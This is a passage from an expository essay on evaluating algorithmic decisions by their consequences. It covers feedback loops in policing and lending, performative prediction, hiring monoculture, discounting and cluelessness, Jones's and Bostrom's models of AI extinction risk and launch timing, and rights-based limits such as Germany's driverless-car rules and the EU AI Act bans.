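A randomised trial in Los Angeles found no significant racial differences in arrests between days when software chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not examine feedback over long-term use. The evidence for runaway feedback loops in policing therefore still comes from models and simulations.

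### Credit scores after a fairness rule

The urn model assumes that patrols don't affect the crime rate, but loans do affect the people who get them. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines how fairness criteria affect borrowers' later credit scores. In its simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan lends only when that chance is above 80 per cent, so it refuses some people whose scores would have risen on average.

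Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 members. Twenty have a 90 per cent chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 70 per cent chance and 60 have a 50 per cent chance. The bank lends to the safest borrowers first.

| Loans to the group | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 20 (the most profitable number) | +10.5 |
| 40 | +12 |
| 44 | +10.5 |
| 72 | 0 |
| 80 | −3 |

A fairness rule that raises the number of loans to between 20 and 44 increases the group's average score more than profit-seeking would. Between 44 and 72 loans, the average score still rises, but by less than it would without the rule. At 72 loans it stays the same, and above 72 it falls.

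Demographic parity, which requires equal lending rates, is most likely to lead to too much lending to the disadvantaged group when that group is small, because the bank then picks a common rate that suits its larger group of customers. Equality of opportunity often requires less extra lending, but Liu and colleagues show that either rule can raise the disadvantaged group's scores, lower them or leave them unchanged. If that group is very unequal internally, equality of opportunity can even make the bank lend less to it than it would with no rule.

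"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" simulated lending with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. It tested two fairness rules: equal lending rates across racial groups, and equal lending rates among people who would repay. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, the first rule lowered Black borrowers' average score. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent so cautiously that neither rule had this effect. Fairness rules are more likely to help a group when the bank underestimates its ability to repay.

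Liu and colleagues prove that a bank seeking only profit never lowers a group's average score, but they assume that the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does. That assumption fails in the small-business example from the first section, where the bank breaks even at 85.7 per cent and the applicant, who stands to gain 20 units or lose 250, breaks even at 92.6 per cent. Profitable lending can then harm borrowers even when there is no fairness rule.

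Their model also stops after one round of loans. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated many rounds with similar data, but under different assumptions about how scores change. Equal lending rates harmed the advantaged group at first but eventually left both groups better off. An evaluator who looked only at the first round could reject a rule that later benefits both groups.

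Fairness may also benefit the lender later. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) judges each lending policy on the population it would create. Suppose fairness is measured only by the worse-off group's losses, and lending to disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leaves them cheaper for the lender to serve than refusing them would. A lender that gives fairness little weight could then give it more at no cost to itself. If fairness instead means equal losses, which may require lending less to the advantaged group, the lender's gain on the disadvantaged group must also outweigh its loss on the advantaged group.

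Valdrighi and colleagues warn that when lenders measure success by accuracy, their results can improve because applicants have become worse off. A lender that refuses people with a 50 per cent chance of repaying is wrong about half of them. If debt lowers their chance to 10 per cent, refusing them is wrong only one time in ten.

All these studies rely on assumptions about how loans change credit scores, and none followed real borrowers under different fairness rules. A credit score is only a proxy for welfare, and in the basic model of Liu and colleagues, a refusal has no effect on the person refused.

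### When people respond to predictions

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Some predictions are meant to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it.

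When people's behaviour changes, developers usually retrain the model on new data, but the new model may change behaviour again. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of model that could end this cycle. Let θ be a model and D(θ) the data that arise once it is in use.

stable model: θₛ = argmin over θ of the loss of θ on D(θₛ)

optimal model: θₒ = argmin over θ of the loss of θ on D(θ)

"Argmin" selects the model with the lowest loss. A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that results from its use, so retraining on that data gives the same model again. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data that would result from its own use.

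Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics works for loans. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers are strong and half are weak. Without the bank's influence, 70 per cent of the strong borrowers and 30 per cent of the weak ones would repay. But the bank's forecasts affect interest rates, so every 10 percentage points that a forecast is above or below 50 per cent moves actual repayment 2 points in the same direction.

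The bank first forecasts repayment rates of 70 and 30 per cent, and the actual rates move to 74 and 26. It retrains and forecasts 74 and 26, and the actual rates move to 74.8 and 25.2. Repeated retraining settles at the stable point of 75 and 25, where the forecasts match actual repayment. The optimal model forecasts about 83 and 17 per cent, while actual repayment is about 77 and 23. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188 at the stable point, because its exaggerated forecasts make borrowers more predictable.

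"Optimal" here means best for the forecaster. Weak borrowers default more often under the optimal model than under the stable one, and neither definition includes their welfare. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, which fits a model to people as they are, from steering, which moves people towards outcomes that the model predicts more accurately. An evaluator who sees only a falling error rate can't tell which of the two caused it.

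Retraining reaches a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function has a suitable shape. Otherwise it may never reach one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a model produces there never contradict it.

Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, describe how an employment office could help make a risk score come true. In Swiss records, jobseekers at high risk of long unemployment had been less likely to get the most effective training, although they stood to benefit most. If an office withheld training because of a high risk score, it would make long unemployment more likely, and the software would continue to look accurate. Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting what would happen to each person with and without training, which would show officials what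 they can change, even if they disagree about whom to help first.

There is plenty of evidence that people respond to scores and targets in practice, as English hospitals did when they relabelled stretchers as beds. The evidence about stable and optimal points is mostly theoretical. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a real dataset, but modelled how people would react.

### One model used by many organisations

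Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same or similar software by many organisations. One worry is that an unexpected shock will make them all fail together. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even without a shock, and even when the shared software is more accurate than the alternatives.

Suppose two employers each hire one of three applicants, choosing in random order. The applicants are worth 10, 2 and 0 units to whichever employer hires them. Each employer has its own software, which ranks the applicants correctly half the time and at random otherwise. Both could switch to a shared program that ranks them correctly 60 per cent of the time and at random otherwise. The table shows one employer's average gain.

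| | The other uses its own software | The other uses the shared program |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own software | 5.29 | 5.08 |
| Uses the shared program | 5.70 | 5.20 |

Each employer does better by switching to the shared program, whatever the other does. But when both switch, each gets 5.20 instead of 5.29. If the shared program ranks the best applicant last, neither employer hires that person, whereas with separate programs the second employer may still hire that person after the first has missed them. The chance that both miss the best applicant rises from 8 to 13 per cent when both switch.

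The best evidence from deployment is in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. The company used 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model. It reused an applicant's game results for 330 days.

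The software recommended rejecting about 42 per cent of applications. If each decision were independent and every position had that rate, about 3 per cent of people who applied to four positions would fail at all four, but 10 per cent did. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent failed at all ten, also more than Bommasani and colleagues expected from chance after allowing for differences between positions.

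They compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, rejection by every company was about as common as chance would predict. But the researchers designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ, so employers deciding independently might also reject many of the same people. The excess rejections may therefore reflect some real differences in ability as well as shared software.

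Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But if people applied to a realistic range of positions, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of failing all of them below 0.1 per cent. If the decisions were independent, they would need ten.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture need not leave more people without work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people miss out whichever software employers use, and an applicant whom one employer ranks second may be the next employer's first choice. The pymetrics data can't settle this because they record recommendations, not who eventually found a job. The reply is weaker for loans. Banks can lend to everyone above a threshold, so a shared model may increase the number of people who cannot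 borrow anywhere.

It still matters who misses out if the same people miss out every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that good software will detect when applicants improve, and that separate programs can also keep rejecting the same person. They take the loss of independent information more seriously. Employers could recover it by averaging many different programs into one shared score, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt this is practical.

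### Methods for evaluating these effects

Simulation is the only one of these methods that can reveal a long feedback loop before it harms anyone. But it includes only the mechanisms its designers thought of. The Baltimore simulation replayed real crime records, so its patrols could detect crimes but never prevent them. Researchers can vary such assumptions, and if the conclusion changes, they know what to measure next.

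In a staged rollout, an organisation introduces a system in a few places first and expands it if the results are good. This can reveal early harm and unexpected reactions from staff, and choosing the order at random makes for a fairer comparison between places with and without the system. A staged rollout can miss effects that appear only when most people use the system. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a recommended driving route that becomes congested. Suppose a main road takes 30 minutes, and a back road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars. An app that sends 50 drivers along the back road saves each of them nine minutes, but if it sends 500, they save no time.

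Monitoring a system after launch can pick up slow changes that a short pilot misses. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) looks at how to detect changes in incoming data caused by a model's own predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that developers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on current data and seeing whether the new version does better. Developers generally cannot use the same data to predict how a different model would perform once people had reacted to it.

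Making a small share of decisions at random helps with this. In the policing example, the force could divide 50 of its 1,000 monthly patrols equally between the districts. In a year those patrols would find about 30 crimes in A and 33 in B, although the main records suggested a ratio of 34 to one. Monitoring also has to look across employers and at individual positions. No single employer could have seen that other employers were rejecting the same applicants. Pymetrics' overall figures passed the usual American test for racial disparity, but about one position in ten failed it for Black applicants.

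An ordinary randomised trial can mislead when participants compete with each other. Suppose a town has 100 vacancies and 200 jobseekers, and software helps a random half of them to apply. If 60 of the helped and 40 of the others find work, the trial shows a gain of 20 percentage points. But employers would have filled all 100 vacancies anyway, so the software only changed who got them. Researchers can detect this by randomising whole towns and comparing total employment. In a similar French study published in 2013, the economist Bruno Crépon and colleagues randomly varied the share of young jobseekers offered help across 235 areas. They found that part of the benefit came at the expense of jobseekers who were not offered help.

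Randomising whole regions or markets can also reveal feedback and the effects of a shared model, if the trial lasts long enough. The trial needs many regions, because one factory closure can distort a comparison between ten towns and ten others. People who commute between regions blur the results, and if every large employer in the country already uses the same vendor, no unaffected region is left for comparison.

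## The distant future and decisions about advanced AI

Researchers can follow a group of towns for several years, but some effects of a decision last for centuries. An evaluator who counts distant effects has to decide how much weight to give them and how to handle the many that nobody can foresee.

### Discounting

Economists usually quote an annual discount rate instead of the discount factor δ. At a rate of 3 per cent, δ is 1 ÷ 1.03, or about 0.97 a year.

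| Annual rate | Present weight of a harm 100 years away | Deaths in 100 years that count as much as one now | Deaths in 500 years that count as much as one now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 37% | 2.7 | 145 |
| 3% | 5% | 19 | 2.6 million |

In 1992 the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against discounting future welfare itself, because they thought distance in time matters no more than distance in space. They imagined a 21-year-old who must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert. Even a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, applied over two thousand years, would divide the weight of the death by more than 400 million, so the dessert might count for more than the death.

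Because money earns interest, £52,000 invested at 3 per cent above inflation will pay for £1 million of flood damage in a century. As Cowen notes in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), this is a reason to discount future money but not future welfare. Another reason to discount future money is that an extra pound will do less good if people are richer by then. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year and welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a pound produces about 2 per cent less welfare for each year of delay.

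Uncertainty about future harm is also separate from discounting. If engineers have a 1 per cent chance each year of finding a way to neutralise some buried waste, the chance that it will still be dangerous in 100 years is 37 per cent. An expected-value calculation already includes that chance, so discounting the harm by 1 per cent a year as well would count the same uncertainty twice.

A discount rate of zero may seem to demand too much. If a sacrifice now brings a benefit every year for ever, the total benefit eventually exceeds the sacrifice, however large, so the present generation might have to give up nearly everything it could spare. Cowen and Parfit preferred to limit the sacrifice directly rather than discount future benefits. Discounting would also excuse grave harms to later people that could easily be avoided.

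In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen says moral philosophers broadly agree that the discount rate for time alone (delta, not to be confused with the discount factor) should be zero. Mogensen argues that a positive rate is still justifiable, because people may favour generations closer to their own. A utilitarian cannot use that argument, because it gives up impartiality. Card and Smith treat the weight of the distant future as a matter of reasonable disagreement.

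Discounting welfare also affects people who are already alive. *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) points out that at an annual discount rate of 3 per cent, with 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people aged 50 counts twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's.

A low discount rate also affects people alive today. Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, shows that under standard assumptions, caring more about the future means caring less about the elderly. Suppose 30-year-olds, who can save at 3 per cent, value a pound at age 70 at 31p today. A planner who discounts at 2 per cent values a pound given to a 70-year-old in 40 years the same as 45p given to a 70-year-old now. To respect both valuations, the planner has to value a pound given to today's 70-year-old the same as 68p given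 to today's 30-year-old.

### Effects nobody can foresee

With little or no discounting of the future, unpredictable effects can dominate an evaluation. Cowen gives the example of a driver who stops at a yellow light. Other people get home slightly later, which changes when they conceive and therefore which children are born. If one of those children's descendants becomes a Hitler or a Lenin, the stop has changed world history. A bank that approves a loan or an app that suggests a different route has the same kind of effects.

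The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this "cluelessness" undermines consequentialism. He reasoned that if an act's unforeseeable effects may be far larger than its foreseeable ones, nobody knows which act has the best results, so nobody can use the theory to decide what to do. Lenman imagined a commander choosing between two D-Day beaches with no military reason to prefer either, except that landing at one would break a dog's leg. Since the choice may settle the future of civilisation, Lenman thought the dog's injury was at best an extremely weak reason to choose the other beach.

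Consequentialists who use expected value can answer that many unknown effects cancel out. Suppose approving a loan and refusing it each have a one in a billion chance of leading to a tyrant who kills 50 million people. The expected harm is 0.05 deaths either way, so the choice depends on the foreseeable effects. One option may still turn out far worse, but nothing known in advance indicates which. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* defends ordinary expected-value judgements against Lenman, and adds that what matters doesn't depend on whether people can keep track of it.

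In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished such simple cases from complex ones, in which people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions. Suppose software helps a charity find the villages where mosquito nets would save the most children. Saving them may increase the population, which may bring more workers and inventors, or more hunger and pollution. But parents who expect their children to survive may also have fewer children. These effects are not symmetrical, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out. If the nets do 10 units of direct good and reasonable estimates of their later effects run from −50 to +80, the total lies between −40 and +90. The evidence does not support choosing the middle of that range as a precise answer.

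Cowen replies that some foreseeable effects are large enough to act on anyway. If a terrorist is about to explode a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, everyone should try to prevent the attack, even though the survivors' descendants might include another Hitler. The bombing would kill millions and could lead to further attacks or wider collapse, so even a rough long-term estimate favours preventing it. Cowen concludes that cluelessness weakens the case for pursuing small benefits, but that there is still reason to pursue large ones.

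He explains the dog example with what he calls the Principle of Roughness, which says that a small advantage need not settle a choice between complicated options that seem roughly equal. The principle also fits the earlier choice between two face recognition systems.

Another of Cowen's arguments is less convincing. There is some chance that an asteroid will soon end human life, in which case only the short-term effects matter. Cowen says this possibility should be decisive if everything later is impossible to estimate. But by the same reasoning, the dog's leg should be decisive in choosing the beach. The argument also fails in complex cases, where the later effects have a range of plausible values and an evaluator cannot set them to zero.

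### What computers cannot work out

Even someone who could foresee the results of every plan would have trouble finding the best one. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of possible actions, as Stenseke's salad bar example showed, and the number of plans grows even faster when the order of actions matters. Four possible actions allow 15 combinations but 64 ordered plans, and ten allow 1,023 combinations but more than 9.8 million ordered plans.

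Predicting the results is also hard. Programmers often represent causes as a network in which the probability of each event depends on other events. Calculations are quick when the events form a simple chain. Stenseke explains that for networks in general, finding an exact probability is NP-hard. This means that no known method stays practical as networks grow, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Finding a reliable approximation is also NP-hard.

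Planning over an unlimited future with incomplete information is undecidable, so no program can find the best plan in every case. Discounting future benefits makes it easier to approximate the best plan. At 3 per cent a year, everything after the next 300 years accounts for less than 0.02 per cent of the value of a steady stream of benefits, so a planner can ignore it. This convenience is not a moral reason to care less about people born later.

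Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This result does not refute consequentialism as a standard of rightness. It concerns the hardest cases, and many real decisions are simpler. For very large decisions, researchers usually leave out most of the world and study a model small enough to solve.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses such models to ask when society should continue developing AI that might make people much richer but might also kill everyone. In the first model, society uses a powerful AI for T years. Consumption per person, c, grows at a rate g, and each year there is a probability h of extinction. If humanity survives, people consume the amount they have reached for ever. Jones gives death a welfare of zero, so

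expected welfare = e^(−hT) × N × u(c) ÷ ρ

The first term is the probability of surviving for T years, N is the number of people, u(c) is one person's welfare in a year, and ρ is the discount rate. N and ρ multiply everything else, so in this model neither affects the best choice of T.

Each extra year of AI raises consumption by g but puts everyone's life at risk. Let v(c) be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should continue as long as

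h × v(c) ≤ g

Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. Suppose AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year. If the annual risk of extinction is 1 per cent, the expected loss in the first year is equivalent to 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss rises to 12 per cent and society should stop at once.

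At the lower risk, society should continue until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones writes welfare as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

and uses ū + log c when γ is 1. Consumption today counts as 1, and Jones sets the constant ū so that v is 6 today. The parameter γ is the curvature of utility: the higher it is, the less a rich person gains from consuming more.

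When γ is 1, v reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. This takes 40 years, with a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, so consumption needs to rise by only 57 per cent. Society should therefore use the AI for about four and a half years, with a 4 per cent risk of extinction. When γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2 per cent risk.

The answers differ so much because welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and cannot exceed 7. For the same reason, poorer people have more to gain from the gamble. Someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and should accept an annual risk of up to 4 per cent for 10 per cent growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8 per cent.

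Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting if AI brings 10 per cent growth or immediate unlimited consumption, with and without a doubling of life expectancy.

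| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lifespan doubled | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, lifespan doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones discounts the future at 1 per cent a year after allowing for births, and deaths add another 1 per cent. When γ is 2, unlimited consumption is therefore worth 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350 units per person now alive, but ordinary growth would provide 325 anyway. The highest risk worth taking is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, the value rises to 7 ÷ 0.015 = 467 units and the acceptable risk rises to 30 per cent, because the ceiling on the value of extra consumption does not apply to extra years of life.

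Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, Jones finds that less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent if lifespans stay the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI doubles lifespans, less discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent. The second result comes partly from a fixed birth rate, which makes the population grow faster for ever when fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling lifespans doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

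### Bostrom's timing for people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the effects on people who already exist. It compares building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since without it everyone now alive will die of other causes.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that the AI immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

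(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. Discounting also lowers it, because most of the benefit is centuries away. At 3 per cent a year, the 1,400 years count as 33 and the 40 years as 18, so the limit falls to 44 per cent.

Waiting may make the AI safer, but some people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, without discounting, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

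(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the present annual death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r measures how fast the risk falls. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the formula gives these waits:

| Fall in the risk each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

Waiting for safer AI is pointless if safety research progresses slowly, and only a short wait is needed if it progresses quickly. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

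But people's interests differ. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them may not live to see a later one. A social welfare function that gives extra weight to the worse off would therefore usually favour an earlier launch. Many people also value their next ten years more than ten years a millennium from now, and few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Allowing for these preferences makes Bostrom's waits longer, but not drastically so.

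### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom explicitly leaves out future generations. A simple calculation shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose eight billion people are alive now, and future people would each live 80 years whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, unless it kills everyone first.

| Who counts | Life-years without AI | Life-years if AI succeeds | Highest acceptable risk |
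|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 0.32 trillion | 11.2 trillion | 97% |
| Also 1 trillion future people | 80.3 trillion | 91.2 trillion | 12% |
| Also 100 trillion future people | 8,000.3 trillion | 8,011.2 trillion | 0.14% |

The choice affects timing even more. If the launch would succeed, a ten-year delay deprives people now alive of about 2.4 trillion life-years. If the delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it saves them only 0.1 trillion, so they should not wait. Counting 100 trillion future people raises the saving to 80 trillion life-years and makes the delay clearly worthwhile. In 2003 Bostrom himself argued that, when future people count, even very long delays can be worth it if they make extinction less likely.

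The table assumes that AI does not benefit future people. If it also gave the trillion future people in the second row 1,400 years each, the acceptable risk would return to 94 per cent. The table also assumes that humanity would survive without AI. If other dangers had a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction and AI would remove them, the acceptable risk in the last row would rise from 0.14 to about 1.1 per cent.

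Bostrom calls his approach person-affecting because it considers only the interests of existing people. Many defenders of such views hold that failing to create someone harms nobody, since no one misses out. Parfit called one difficulty for this position the non-identity problem. Suppose a careless way of burying nuclear waste will kill people in 300 years. The policy changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born, so its victims would never have existed under a safer policy. If their lives are worth living overall, the careless policy is not worse for them, yet most people think it is wrong.

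Utilitarians who add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live avoid this difficulty but face another. On their view, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish, because its total welfare would be higher. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers look for a position between the two views, for example by giving some weight to creating happy people, but less than to providing the same benefit to people who exist anyway.

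### Objections to acting on the estimates

Jones admits that his annual risks of 1 and 2 per cent are "completely made up". In the model with γ at 1, raising the risk from 1 to 2 per cent changes the advice from 40 years of AI to none. Calculation errors can matter too. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's work to include pauses, and in August 2025 Houlden reported a programming error that had hidden cases in which some pause was best.

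Defenders can reply that people will make decisions about AI anyway, and that models show which assumptions those decisions depend on. Jones offers his models for that purpose, not as an answer. If someone thinks γ is at least 2, for instance, a promise of enormous wealth should matter much less to them than credible evidence of longer lives. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom likewise advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

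Decision-makers may still treat Bostrom's paper as a guide to policy. It warns that it supports no particular policy, but a figure such as 97 per cent is easier to repeat than the assumptions behind it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He had already worried that politicians might take an earlier argument of Bostrom's literally as a guide to policy, and he thinks the danger is greater now.

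The models also omit things that people care about. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one objection is that life-years do not capture people's wish for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. The respondent accepts this but defends studying one part of a complicated ethical question at a time, and adds that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for parents favours an earlier one. Jones acknowledges a similar gap in his model, which treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and so would accept less risk.

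Another missing option is to pay for safety. Jones's 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a later paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk. His earlier figures suggest a large amount. In them, the life of a typical 40-year-old is worth about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth roughly $100,000 to that person, without counting any future generation.

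Large future populations create the opposite danger, that a guess about a tiny change in risk outweighs everything else. With 100 trillion future people, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth 8 million life-years, as much as saving 200,000 people who have 40 years left. Nobody can measure a change that small, or even tell whether a given policy raises or lowers the risk. A pause might give researchers time to make AI safer, but Bostrom warns that it might also move the work to military projects or less careful countries. These possibilities do not simply cancel out, so this is a case of complex cluelessness. A consequentialist therefore has reason to prefer policies whose benefits are large and supported by evidence.

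Even the value of testing before launch depends on whose lives are counted. Suppose the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1 or 99 per cent, and a year of tests would reveal which. On Bostrom's figures, people now alive can expect an average of 700 more years if the AI is launched at once and 696 if the launch waits for the tests. If the tests took only three months, the average would be 709 years, so they would benefit from waiting. If the calculation also includes 100 trillion future people, even the year of tests is clearly worthwhile.

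## Rights, constraints and the authority to decide

Better evidence would settle many disputes about loans, liver transplants, bail and the risks of AI, but some objections to consequentialist evaluation would remain even if evaluators measured every outcome correctly. People may have rights that an institution should respect even when overriding them would produce a better total outcome. A rule that maximises the total also ignores how people came to need help, and whoever writes the rule chooses an objective for everyone else.

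### Jailing people for predicted crimes

Suppose a court knows that each of 100 defendants has a 60 per cent chance of seriously assaulting someone if released. A year in jail reduces a defendant's welfare by 10 units, and an assault reduces its victim's by 30. Jailing all 100 causes a loss of 1,000 units and prevents an expected loss of 1,800, so a utilitarian has reason to do it. Yet about 40 of the defendants would have harmed nobody, and none of the 100 has committed the assault that the court wants to prevent.

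Narayanan and colleagues ask whether it is right to take away someone's freedom because of a prediction instead of a finding of guilt. They add that predictions of crime can be barely more accurate than a coin toss. Better predictions would not remove the objection, because even if the chance of an assault were 95 per cent, a court would be jailing someone for something they could still decide not to do.

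Few legal systems apply this principle without exception. Health authorities can quarantine people who have done nothing wrong, and in 1987 the US Supreme Court allowed judges to hold dangerous defendants before trial. Defenders of rights can reply that quarantine is usually short and does not treat patients as wrongdoers. But the same reasoning would justify some preventive detention, in better conditions than jail. Many deontologists also accept that a right can give way when enough lives are at stake, although they struggle to explain why the threshold should be one number rather than another.

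A constraint can also seem paradoxical, because it forbids violating one person's rights even to prevent several similar violations by others. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked why, if violations are so bad, we should not minimise them. Frances Kamm answered that rights express a status. If it were permissible to sacrifice one person to save five others from being sacrificed, all six would be people whom others may sacrifice. Consequentialists can reply that the five would probably rather survive than have the status of people who may not be sacrificed.

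### Germany's rules for driverless cars

The German transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission in 2016 to consider what automated cars should do in an emergency. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules. One is a consequentialist test, under which regulators should license automated driving only if it causes less harm than human drivers do. Other rules limit how a car may reduce harm. *What’s right and what’s wrong in a world where machines drive us* (Engineering News) reports that a car in an unavoidable accident may not distinguish between people by features such as age, gender or physical and mental abilities.

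The commission also forbade offsetting victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable. It tried to reconcile these positions by distinguishing a decision to sacrifice a particular person from a program that lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in danger.

Suppose a car's brakes fail and it must hit either one pedestrian or a group of three. If each of the four people is equally likely to be the one walking alone, a program that spares the group gives each a 25 per cent risk. A program that chooses at random gives each a 50 per cent risk, so all four have reason to prefer the first. But the first program would disadvantage someone who always walks alone, even though it uses no personal features, because that person would face a 100 per cent risk.

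The ban on using age can reduce the years of life saved, since a car that maximised them would steer towards an 80-year-old to avoid a 20-year-old. A consequentialist might still support the ban because cameras misjudge ages, such emergencies are rare, and older people would fear the cars. The commission's reason was the equal dignity of every person, which would still apply if cameras judged ages perfectly. Germany's constitutional court reasoned similarly in 2006, when it overturned a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners with innocent passengers on board.

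The commission could only advise, but parliament later made some of its advice binding. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes the resulting law as the first national framework for "level four" vehicles, which need no human driver in the conditions they are designed for. According to the law firm CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, these vehicles may not put one life before another because of personal characteristics, but the law does not explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments. It therefore seems to allow a program that reduces the number of victims.

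### Prohibitions in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI outright, and its first bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu bans social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. A city that used such a score to refuse housing to people who returned library books late would break the law, even if more people then returned their books on time.

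The EU AI Act also bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban exists because people should be judged on what they have done, not on what software predicts they will do. The ban is narrow and does not cover predictions about places, administrative offences or systems used only for national security. Software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime also remains legal, but it counts as "high-risk" and needs extra safeguards.

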